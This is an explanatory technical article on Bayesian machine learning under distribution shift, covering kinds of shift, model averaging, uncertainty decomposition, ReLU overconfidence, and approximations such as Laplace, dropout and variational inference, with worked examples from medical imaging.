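# Bayesian machine learning and distribution shift

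## What distribution shift is and how a Bayesian model predicts

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. Developers commonly assume there is no such difference when they hold back part of a dataset and use the model's score on that part to forecast its later performance. The forecast can be badly wrong if the later data differ. One response is Bayesian machine learning, in which practitioners keep a probability distribution over many models compatible with the training data instead of fitting a single model. They average these models' predictions and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

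*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes one for detecting tumours in small image patches. The patches come from stained lymph node slides of breast cancer patients at five hospitals. Standard networks reached 93.2% accuracy on held-back patches from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and 70.3% on patches from a hospital absent from the training data. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The size of the drop is less certain than its existence, because repeated training runs differed by several percentage points and the two scores come from different patches. The new hospital's slides may simply be harder, a weakness of such comparisons that Koh and colleagues acknowledge.

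### Kinds of shift

We write *x* for an input (here, a patch) and *y* for the correct output (tumour or no tumour). The distribution of the data has two parts. P(*x*) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) describes how the correct output depends on the input.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. The new hospital stains its slides differently, so the colours change, but a pathologist would still give each patch the same label. Koh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets. A change of scanner has a comparable effect. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model developed on images from a high-resolution research scanner and then used in ordinary clinics, where the scanners are weaker and the patients have a different mix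 of ages.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to none of the training classes. Suppose the new hospital also sends slides from patients with lymphoma, a cancer that begins in the lymphatic system itself. A classifier trained only on "breast metastasis" and "normal tissue" must still divide its probability between those two classes, and both are wrong.

The relation between input and output can also change, which many authors call concept shift. A new guideline might change which clusters of cells count as a tumour, so that a patch identical to a training patch now has a different correct label, and nothing in the image shows the change. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, rank this as the most severe form of shift, because the function the model learned is out of date.

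A change in how common a disease is can have the same effect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). If a shadow on the lung were ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, the correct probability of pneumonia given that shadow would be 84% at Mount Sinai's prevalence and about 11% at the NIH's, even though the disease looks the same in both places.

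Terminology varies between papers, which makes them hard to compare. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, group new classes and redefined classes as "semantic shifts", while *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses "concept shift" for new classes. The distinction between new and redefined classes matters in practice because a model should abstain when it meets a new class, but needs new labels and retraining when a class is redefined.

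A real move between hospitals usually involves several of these changes at once. Castro and colleagues warn that if the new data may differ from the old in any way at all, any method can perform arbitrarily poorly, and learning from the training set is arguably pointless. Each method therefore depends on some assumption about what stays fixed.

### Predicting correctly and recognising the unfamiliar

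Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and they pose two separate tasks. OOD generalisation means predicting correctly on them. OOD detection means recognising that they are different, so that the system can withhold an answer or call a human. The hospital wants the right label for a patch with an unfamiliar stain, but it wants an alarm for the lymphoma slide because there is no right label to give.

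Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation and semantic shift to test detection. The two aims can conflict, because a detector that rejects every differently stained patch discards many that the classifier would have labelled correctly. But Yang and colleagues accept that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, a model may reasonably reject any input that differs from its training data.

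Generalisation has been hard to achieve through training alone. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods meant to make models robust across hospitals or similar groupings. On the unseen hospital, the methods scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. Results varied too much between runs to show that the methods do harm, but there was no sign that they help.

Castro and colleagues point out that images in clinical use arrive without verified labels, so a hospital may have no direct way to see that accuracy has fallen. A warning based on the model's own uncertainty would need no labels, which explains much of the interest in uncertainty as a safety measure.

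### From Bayes' rule to a prediction

A neural network computes its output from its weights, adjustable numbers that can run into the billions. Let *w* stand for one complete setting of the weights and *D* for the training data. The Bayesian procedure, as Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set it out, begins with a prior p(*w*), the probability given to each setting before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(*D*|*w*) is the probability of the observed training labels if setting *w* were correct. Bayes' rule combines the two:

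$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior, the probability of each setting after seeing the data. The denominator is the same for every *w* and only makes the probabilities sum to one. A Bayesian neural network has such a posterior over its weights instead of one fixed setting.

To predict the label *y*\* of a new input *x*\*, Bayesian model averaging takes the prediction of every setting and weights it by its posterior probability:

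$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose only three settings are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give one patch tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The averaged prediction is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67.

The usual alternative keeps only the most probable setting, called the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)\right]$$

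In the example, the MAP solution predicts 0.9, which leaves out the uncertainty from the other two settings. Ordinary training approximates this calculation. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the term log p(*w*) becomes a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia networks with this penalty and a loss equivalent to the likelihood term, so the networks approximate a MAP solution even though nobody described them as Bayesian.

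Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers draw a limited number of weight settings and average their predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, approximates the posterior closely but requires much computation. Substitutes that require less include deep ensembles, which average the predictions of a few networks trained separately from different random starts. Arbel and colleagues note that it is also hard to choose a sensible prior over weights, because the link between the weights and the function a network computes is obscure.

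Under covariate shift, the averaging formula still applies as written, because it conditions on the input and does not model how often such inputs occur. The quality of its prediction depends on the prior and on how much the training data constrain the models at *x*\*. When the relation between input and output has changed, *D* is evidence about a relation that no longer holds. Under semantic shift, the formula assigns all its probability to classes that do not include the true one.

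### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A forecast of 50% can mean that the outcome is a toss-up or that the models cannot agree. Entropy makes it possible to separate the two. For a yes/no outcome with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It equals 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits as follows:

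$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that remains within each model because the outcome itself is noisy or ambiguous. The epistemic part is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part. It measures how much the models disagree, and equals the information we should expect the true label to give about which model is right.

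The table works this through for two equally weighted models, A and B, that each give a probability of tumour.

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

In the top row, both models are uncertain about the patch, perhaps because it is blurred, and more training data would not help. In the middle row, each model is confident but their predictions conflict. Both rows have an average of 0.50 and a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the averaged forecast alone cannot distinguish them. More data could resolve the disagreement in the middle row because, as Arbel and colleagues explain, enough data can remove uncertainty about the model but not noise in the observations.

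The bottom row shows a limit of the method. The epistemic part is zero whenever the models make the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. For a single MAP network, it is zero on every input because there is no other model to compare it with.

### Measures and test sets

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a classifier is 90% confident on a group of patches and right on 70% of them, that bin's gap is 0.20. A classifier that answered "50%" for every patch in the tumour dataset would have an ECE of zero, since half the patches contain tumour, but it would be useless for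 identifying which ones do.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) reveals such a model. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and lower is better. Confident mistakes raise the average most. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.95 on the correct answer contributes about 0.05, a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0.

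Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires other measures. A detector gives each input a score for how familiar it appears, such as the highest class probability, and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds and equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

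Medical researchers also use AUROC for diagnosis, with sick and healthy patients as the two groups, but a high score can be misleading. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia-detection network on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the pooled images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the source hospital almost without error, so the pneumonia network's 0.931 may partly reflect where patients were treated.

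CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C are altered versions of two standard image test sets, made by adding noise, blur and similar damage while keeping the original labels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10-C applies the damage at several levels of severity, so experimenters can increase covariate shift in steps. However, Koh and colleagues caution that robustness to artificial damage may not carry over to the shifts between real hospitals or cameras.

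Researchers disagree about how far the average over models, and the disagreement among those models, can be trusted on shifted data. Advocates of the full Bayesian approach argue that averaging matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where models that fit the training data equally well can give very different answers. A more pragmatic group argues that deep ensembles and other approximations provide most of the benefit with much less computation. Sceptics reply that the training data provide little information about inputs far from them, so predictions there depend largely on a prior that nobody chose with such inputs in mind.

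## The case for averaging over many models when inputs are unfamiliar

Training data rarely determine one setting of a neural network's weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) points out that practitioners often fit networks with millions of weights to datasets with thousands of examples. Many settings then fit the examples about equally well, and each represents a different hypothesis about how outputs depend on inputs.

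Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that approximates the whole posterior with a point mass at the MAP solution. This approximation is adequate when the posterior is sharply peaked and the plausible parameter settings give similar predictions. Because all the plausible settings had to fit the training labels, they mostly agree on inputs that resemble the training data, but they can disagree elsewhere. In regression, the variety of solutions consistent with the data grows with distance from it.

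Suppose two tumour classifiers perform equally well at the hospitals that supplied the training slides, but one relies on the shape of the cell nuclei and the other on the shade of the stain. Their predictions could diverge sharply at a hospital that stains its slides differently. A developer who kept only one would see a single confident answer, with no sign that an equally good classifier gave the opposite answer. Wilson and Izmailov consider this neglect of epistemic uncertainty the fundamental reason that networks' predicted probabilities tend to be too high.

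*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) credits Yarin Gal's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) for a principal goal of the field, that a network should have low confidence in cases that neither its training data nor prior information explains well. *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a system could use that low confidence to postpone a decision until more data arrive or to call in a human expert.

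Papamarkou and colleagues compare the Bayesian approach with conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning roughly that the order in which old and new cases arrive carries no information. Distribution shift generally violates exchangeability. A Bayesian model does not need it, though its prior and likelihood must still suit the new data.

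In the same paper, Papamarkou and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with a chemistry question they asked two chatbots in January 2024. Both accepted "osmium tetroxide" as the name for the formula of sulfuric acid, Bing Chat with a stated confidence of 100% and Llama-2-70B with 90%. The example shows why better uncertainty estimates would be useful, but it is not evidence that a Bayesian version of either system would have provided them. Papamarkou and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle to wide adoption of Bayesian methods.

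### Evidence that the average widens away from the data

Wilson and Izmailov tested the argument on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough to compute the Bayesian average almost exactly by combining 200 runs of HMC. The training points lay in separate clusters. An average of 50 separately trained networks gave much the same epistemic uncertainty between the clusters as the near-exact calculation. A standard approximation that explored the weights around only one solution was extremely overconfident there.

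The comparison suggests that the number of models matters less than how much their predictions differ. Two models with different weights may compute almost the same function, so the second adds very little to the average. Models with similar weights tend to be redundant in this way, whereas separate training runs often produce models that fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs.

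Wilson and Izmailov also compared methods of averaging on CIFAR-10 photographs that had been artificially damaged in 16 ways, at five levels of severity. Their method, MultiSWAG, trains several networks separately, fits a bell curve to the weights around each solution and draws 20 models from each curve. On heavily blurred images, it had a substantially better negative log-likelihood than a deep ensemble, which uses only one model from each training run. On lightly blurred images, it helped most when few networks were trained. Trends were similar for the other kinds of damage.

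The larger benefit under heavier damage fits the theory, although the experiment covers only covariate shift and not the arrival of new classes.

### A straight line extended beyond its data

Linear regression lets us work out the mechanism exactly, because each step has a simple formula. Let the output be *y* = *wx* plus noise with variance 0.25. The line passes through the origin, so its slope *w* is the only unknown. The prior on *w* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The five training inputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

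For a normal prior and normal noise, precision (one divided by the variance) adds up. The prior contributes 1, and each training point contributes its squared input divided by the noise variance:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(w \mid D)} = 1 + \frac{1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1}{0.25} = 11$$

The posterior variance of the slope is therefore 1/11, and its standard deviation is about 0.30. An error in the slope changes the prediction by that error multiplied by *x*, so the variance of a new observation at *x* is

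$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \frac{x^2}{11} + 0.25$$

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. They sum to 0.273 at *x* = 0.5, which is inside the range of the training data, and to 9.34 at *x* = 10, so the standard deviation rises from 0.52 to 3.06. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for 8% of the variance at *x* = 0.5 and 97% at *x* = 10.

A MAP solution has one slope, so its predictive uncertainty includes only the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 at both points. Its 95% interval extends 0.98 either side of the prediction. If the assumptions of the Bayesian model are correct, that interval contains the outcome about 94% of the time at *x* = 0.5 but only about 25% of the time at *x* = 10. A developer who checked the interval only within the training range would therefore notice almost nothing wrong.

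The wider Bayesian interval accounts for uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the relation is a straight line. If the true curve bends after *x* = 1, no choice of parameters lets this model represent it. More data from the original range would concentrate the posterior around the best slope for that range and narrow the interval at *x* = 10.

Wilson and Izmailov address this problem with a very flexible model. They ask the reader to choose between a straight line, a cubic curve and a polynomial of degree 10,000 to model monthly airline passenger numbers. Most audiences choose one of the first two for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov prefer the third because it includes the other two as special cases and because some setting of its coefficients will describe reality better than either could. They add that the prior must make reasonable functions more probable than unreasonable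 ones. Without such a prior, a flexible model would spread probability too thinly to learn efficiently.

### A model that returns to its prior

A Gaussian process is one way to combine flexibility with such a preference. It places a prior directly on functions and treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal. A formula called a kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes this relationship fade with distance:

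$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior variance is 1 in this version, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the relationship fades. Let the prior mean be 0, the length scale 1, and suppose there is a single observation *y*₀ with noise variance 0.01. At distance *r* from that observation, the function has posterior mean and variance

$$\text{mean} = \frac{e^{-r^2/2}}{1.01}\, y_0, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2}}{1.01}$$

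The table gives the results for an observed value of 2.

| Distance from the observation | Predicted mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

At distance 3, the observation has almost no influence, and the model has returned to its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. Advocates want this behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The variance levels off at 1, whereas in the straight-line model it grows without limit because each possible line continues indefinitely.

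The return to the prior is a property of the RBF kernel, and some other kernels lack it. With a length scale of 10 instead of 1, the variance at distance 3 would be only about 0.10. Whoever specifies the prior therefore decides, in effect, how far an input must be from the data before the model treats it as unfamiliar.

A model flexible enough to fit pure noise can still have a prior that favours functions that capture real patterns. Wilson and Izmailov trained a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and it fitted every label. Its accuracy on test images was 10.4%, about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When they trained the same model on the correct labels, its test accuracy was 54.3%.

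Wilson and Izmailov examined which functions a neural network's prior favors. They drew random weights for a small network and, without training it, compared its outputs on pairs of MNIST digits. The outputs were consistently more alike for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They take this as evidence that even a vague prior over weights produces sensible functions, because the network's structure suits images. But they compared only digits, and a prior that groups digits sensibly might still give poor results on other images.

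### Why a ReLU classifier becomes certain

Most neural networks are built from functions that do not fade with distance. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

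Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a steadily increasing number eventually moves it into an outer region, where it stays. This happens because there are only finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the input cannot leave one and later re-enter it.

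In that outer region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows, so the gap between the highest score and the others widens without limit. Softmax converts scores into probabilities using exponentials, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides every score by the same constant, does not help because the gap still grows without limit after the division.

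Hein and colleagues confirmed the effect by scaling up images of random noise until standard networks were 99.9% confident about them. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, networks trained on four datasets still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

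### A posterior over the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a posterior over a small part of a network can stop the network's confidence from rising towards certainty. Their method keeps every layer of a trained classifier fixed except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features produced by the earlier layers. It uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the last layer's weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values and sets the distribution's width from the curvature of the posterior there.

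In a two-class problem, a network normally produces one score, and the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the score into a probability. With a distribution over the last-layer weights, the score has a mean *m* and a variance *v*. The average probability is approximately

$$p \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The approximation comes from replacing the sigmoid with a rescaled cumulative normal curve, whose average can be computed exactly. A larger variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the classifier's decisions and accuracy stay the same.

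Suppose the mean score is 2*d* at distance *d* from the data. Far from the data, the features also grow in proportion to *d*, and so does the effect of an error in a last-layer weight. The regression example had the same structure, with an error in the slope multiplied by *x*. The standard deviation of the score is therefore proportional to *d* and its variance to *d*². If the variance equals *d*², then at large distances

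$$\frac{2d}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d^2/8}} \longrightarrow \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/8}} \approx 3.19, \qquad \sigma(3.19) \approx 0.96$$

If the variance is 4*d*², the limit inside the sigmoid is half as large and the confidence tends to 0.83.

| Distance *d* | Fixed weights | Variance *d*² | Variance 4*d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

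In both Bayesian columns, confidence rises with distance but levels off short of certainty, because the mean score and its standard deviation grow at the same rate and their ratio settles at a constant. Neither limit is 0.5, the probability that would express complete ignorance between two classes.

The general theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues has the same form. Let ‖μ‖ be the length of the vector of mean last-layer weights, and let λ be the posterior variance in the direction where it is smallest. The confidence far from the data cannot exceed

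$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}}\right)$$

With a length of 2 and a smallest variance of 1, this ceiling is 0.96. If the smallest variance were 0.01, the ceiling would be almost exactly 1. The theorem therefore does little to rule out overconfidence when the data determine even one combination of weights very precisely, although the actual confidence may be well below the ceiling.

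Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, and used random noise images multiplied by 100 as distant inputs. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% with fixed weights to 50.6% with the last-layer posterior. For a pair of MNIST digits it fell from 100% to 67.5%.

Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair and from 99.9% to 79.4% for the MNIST pair. This drop came from the choice of a wide posterior, and accuracy was unaffected because the decisions did not change. A higher prior variance lowers confidence on all inputs, and Kristiadi and colleagues chose its value by rewarding high confidence on ordinary images and low confidence on random noise. The distant test images were scaled-up noise of the same kind, so the experiment measures the combined effect of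 Bayesian averaging and this tuning.

Results for more than two classes, which the theorem does not cover, were uneven. With noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but confidence remained at 99.9% for a ten-class MNIST network. A posterior over all layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but it took 21.5 seconds to make predictions for the test set, compared with 0.9 seconds for the last-layer method. Treating only the last layer is attractive mainly because it requires little computation, but the MNIST result shows that it can fail to lower confidence.

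### Making the doubt grow faster than the score

Later in 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining confidence to the network's finite number of ReLU features, because of which the variance of the score can grow only as the square of the distance from the data. They proposed adding infinitely many ReLUs at regular intervals leading away from the data.

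Each additional unit outputs zero until the input passes some point *c*. Beyond that point, its contribution to the variance grows as (*d* − *c*)². The number of active units increases with distance, and along one dimension their combined contribution is proportional to

$$\int_0^d (d-c)^2\, dc = \frac{d^3}{3}$$

The variance therefore grows as *d*³ and the standard deviation as *d*^1.5, while the mean score grows as *d*. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, so the confidence tends to 0.5. The new theorem covers any number of classes, and with *C* classes the confidence tends to 1/*C*.

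Confidence can approach this limit slowly. In the worked example, adding *d*³ to the variance of *d*² would reduce the confidence at distance 10 from 0.96 to 0.72, and the confidence at distance 100 would still be 0.58.

The additional units need no training. Together they form a Gaussian process with mean zero and negligible variance near the data, so developers can add them to an already trained Bayesian network without changing its mean scores. Kristiadi and colleagues added them to networks trained on four image datasets, then scaled up the pixel values of the test images. Networks with only a last-layer posterior never reached uniform confidence, and they fell furthest short on MNIST. With the additional units, the networks reached it on all four datasets at fairly small multipliers.

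Realistic inputs are rarely that far from the training data, and the added variance grows slowly near it. So Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the construction to the network's internal representations, where an unusual image may lie far from the training images even if its pixel values do not. They tested how well confidence separated ordinary images from those in five other datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the MNIST network with only a last-layer posterior accepted 24.8% of the unfamiliar ones, and adding the construction reduced this to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, the rate barely changed, from 29.8% to 29.6%.

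Those results came from tuning the added variance only on ordinary validation images. When the researchers also tuned it on artificial noise images, the CIFAR-10 figure improved to 24.2%, but calibration on ordinary test images worsened slightly. They explain that unfamiliar images often lie close to the training data, so a simple adjustment cannot give them high variance while keeping variance low for ordinary images.

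The same three researchers later acknowledged that the guarantees apply only in the limit, as inputs move very far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that Bayesian networks often perform poorly on outliers closer to the training data and tend to lag behind the best non-Bayesian methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They attribute this lag to the competing methods' use of unfamiliar data in training, which Bayesian methods had generally left out.

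Researchers have also trained Bayesian networks on examples of unfamiliar data, in the simplest version by adding a "none" class. The resulting networks were competitive with recent non-Bayesian methods that also used such examples. In a two-dimensional illustration, a non-Bayesian network trained this way had suitable confidence near the data but was overconfident far from it, where the Bayesian versions were less overconfident. The posterior therefore still helped far from the data, but the improvement on nearby outliers depended on someone choosing suitable examples in advance.

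## The case for ensembles and other cheap approximations

Supporters of approximations that need little compute care more about whether an uncertainty estimate is useful and practical to compute than about whether it comes from the true posterior. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, mention a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the uncertain ones to a person. Such a system needs an uncertainty estimate that rises for illegible or unfamiliar envelopes, and its operator has little reason to ask how closely that estimate follows Bayes' rule.

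*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that Bayesian neural networks have gained little traction in practice, and that critics find them awkward to build and tune, slow to train and hard to apply to large models. These difficulties have kept many developers from using them. Ensembles and the other methods in this section all produce a spread of predictions with far less computation than a close approximation to the posterior requires. They differ in what makes that spread grow, and so in whether it grows on unfamiliar inputs.

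### A test case with two features

Suppose a model gives each slide a tumour score based on two features, the shape of the cell nuclei (*x*₁) and the shade of the stain (*x*₂):

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observed scores contain noise with variance 1. Both features equal 1 on all ten training slides, so the training data constrain the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ but not the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂. A new hospital uses a different stain, so its slides have *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, and their score is *w*₁ − *w*₂.

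The posterior in this model is a normal distribution with the precision matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each diagonal entry is the sum of 1 from the prior and 10 from the slides. The off-diagonal entries are nonzero because the two features always occurred together. Inverting the matrix gives the score a variance of 2/21, about 0.10, on a slide like those in the training set, and a variance of 2 on a slide from the new hospital. The prior alone also gives a variance of 2, so the ten training slides did not reduce the model's uncertainty about the new hospital's slides. A method that uses less compute should reproduce at least part of this increase in variance to give a warning.

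### Monte Carlo dropout

Many developers train networks with dropout, which sets a random selection of units to zero for each example to discourage overfitting. They normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same input through the network many times with a different random selection each time, and average the outputs. The variance across the passes measures uncertainty about the model. They proved that dropout training in effect approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Gaussian process with several layers.

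The method requires no extra training or storage, and it works on any existing network trained with dropout. Each prediction needs many passes through the network. These can run in parallel, so the user need not wait longer, but the total computation still grows with the number of passes.

In the test case, suppose both trained weights equal 1 and dropout keeps each feature with probability 0.9. Each feature then contributes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the score has a variance of 0.18 on both kinds of slide, so the method does not show greater uncertainty at the new hospital. With a thousand training slides, the exact variance on a familiar slide falls to 0.001, but the dropout variance stays at 0.18. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, also criticize Monte Carlo dropout because it does not converge to a single model even when the true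 posterior does.

The spread of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions depends on the size of the network's features. In a ReLU network, the features usually grow as the input moves far from the training data, so the spread grows too. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to extrapolate. At a distant point, the ordinary network predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted an implausible value, but with a wide uncertainty band. Gal and Ghahramani also tried tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, which limits how far the spread can grow. They drew that network's band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

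### Mean-field variational inference

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replaced each fixed weight with a bell curve that has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The "mean-field" assumption is that the weights vary independently. Training looks for the set of bell curves *q* that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]$$

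The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from the prior. The second term falls as *q* fits the training labels better. Minimising their sum is equivalent to minimising the divergence between *q* and the true posterior.

Each training step draws random noise ε, sets every weight to μ + σε, and computes the usual gradients at those weights. It then uses these gradients to adjust both μ and σ. To make a prediction, the developer draws several sets of weights from the learned bell curves and averages the network's outputs.

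The network has twice as many parameters to learn and store, and each draw needs its own forward pass. Daxberger and colleagues add that variational training tends to be slow and unstable without careful tuning. In their timing tests, it took two to five times as long as a single MAP network.

The independence assumption fails in the test case. Only the sum of the two weights has to fit the training slides, so in the exact posterior either weight can vary widely as long as the other compensates. Independent bell curves cannot represent this dependence. The best ones have a variance of 1/11 each, compared with 11/21 for each weight in the exact posterior. They give the score a variance of 0.18 on both kinds of slide, which is too high for familiar slides and far too low for the new hospital's.

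### A bell curve around one trained network

The Laplace approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues used on the last layer, can also cover all of a network's weights. Daxberger and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. Find the MAP solution *ŵ* by ordinary training.
2. Compute the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the regularised loss at *ŵ*. A large value means that the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, so the data and prior determine that weight closely.
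3. Approximate the posterior with a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of this matrix:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat{w},\, H^{-1}\big)$$

The developer can then draw weight settings from this distribution and average their predictions, or treat the output as a linear function of the weights near *ŵ*, which gives the variance of the output directly. Daxberger and colleagues warn that drawing samples can work poorly with the usual approximations to the Hessian.

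Those approximations are necessary because a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The simplest keeps only the diagonal. A more accurate one, called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), represents each layer's block as a product of two much smaller matrices. In the test case, the full Hessian reproduces the exact variances of 0.10 and 2 because the posterior is a bell curve. The diagonal version gives 0.18 for both, the same as the mean-field answer. Daxberger and colleagues found diagonal versions significantly worse than KFAC on image data and advise against them.

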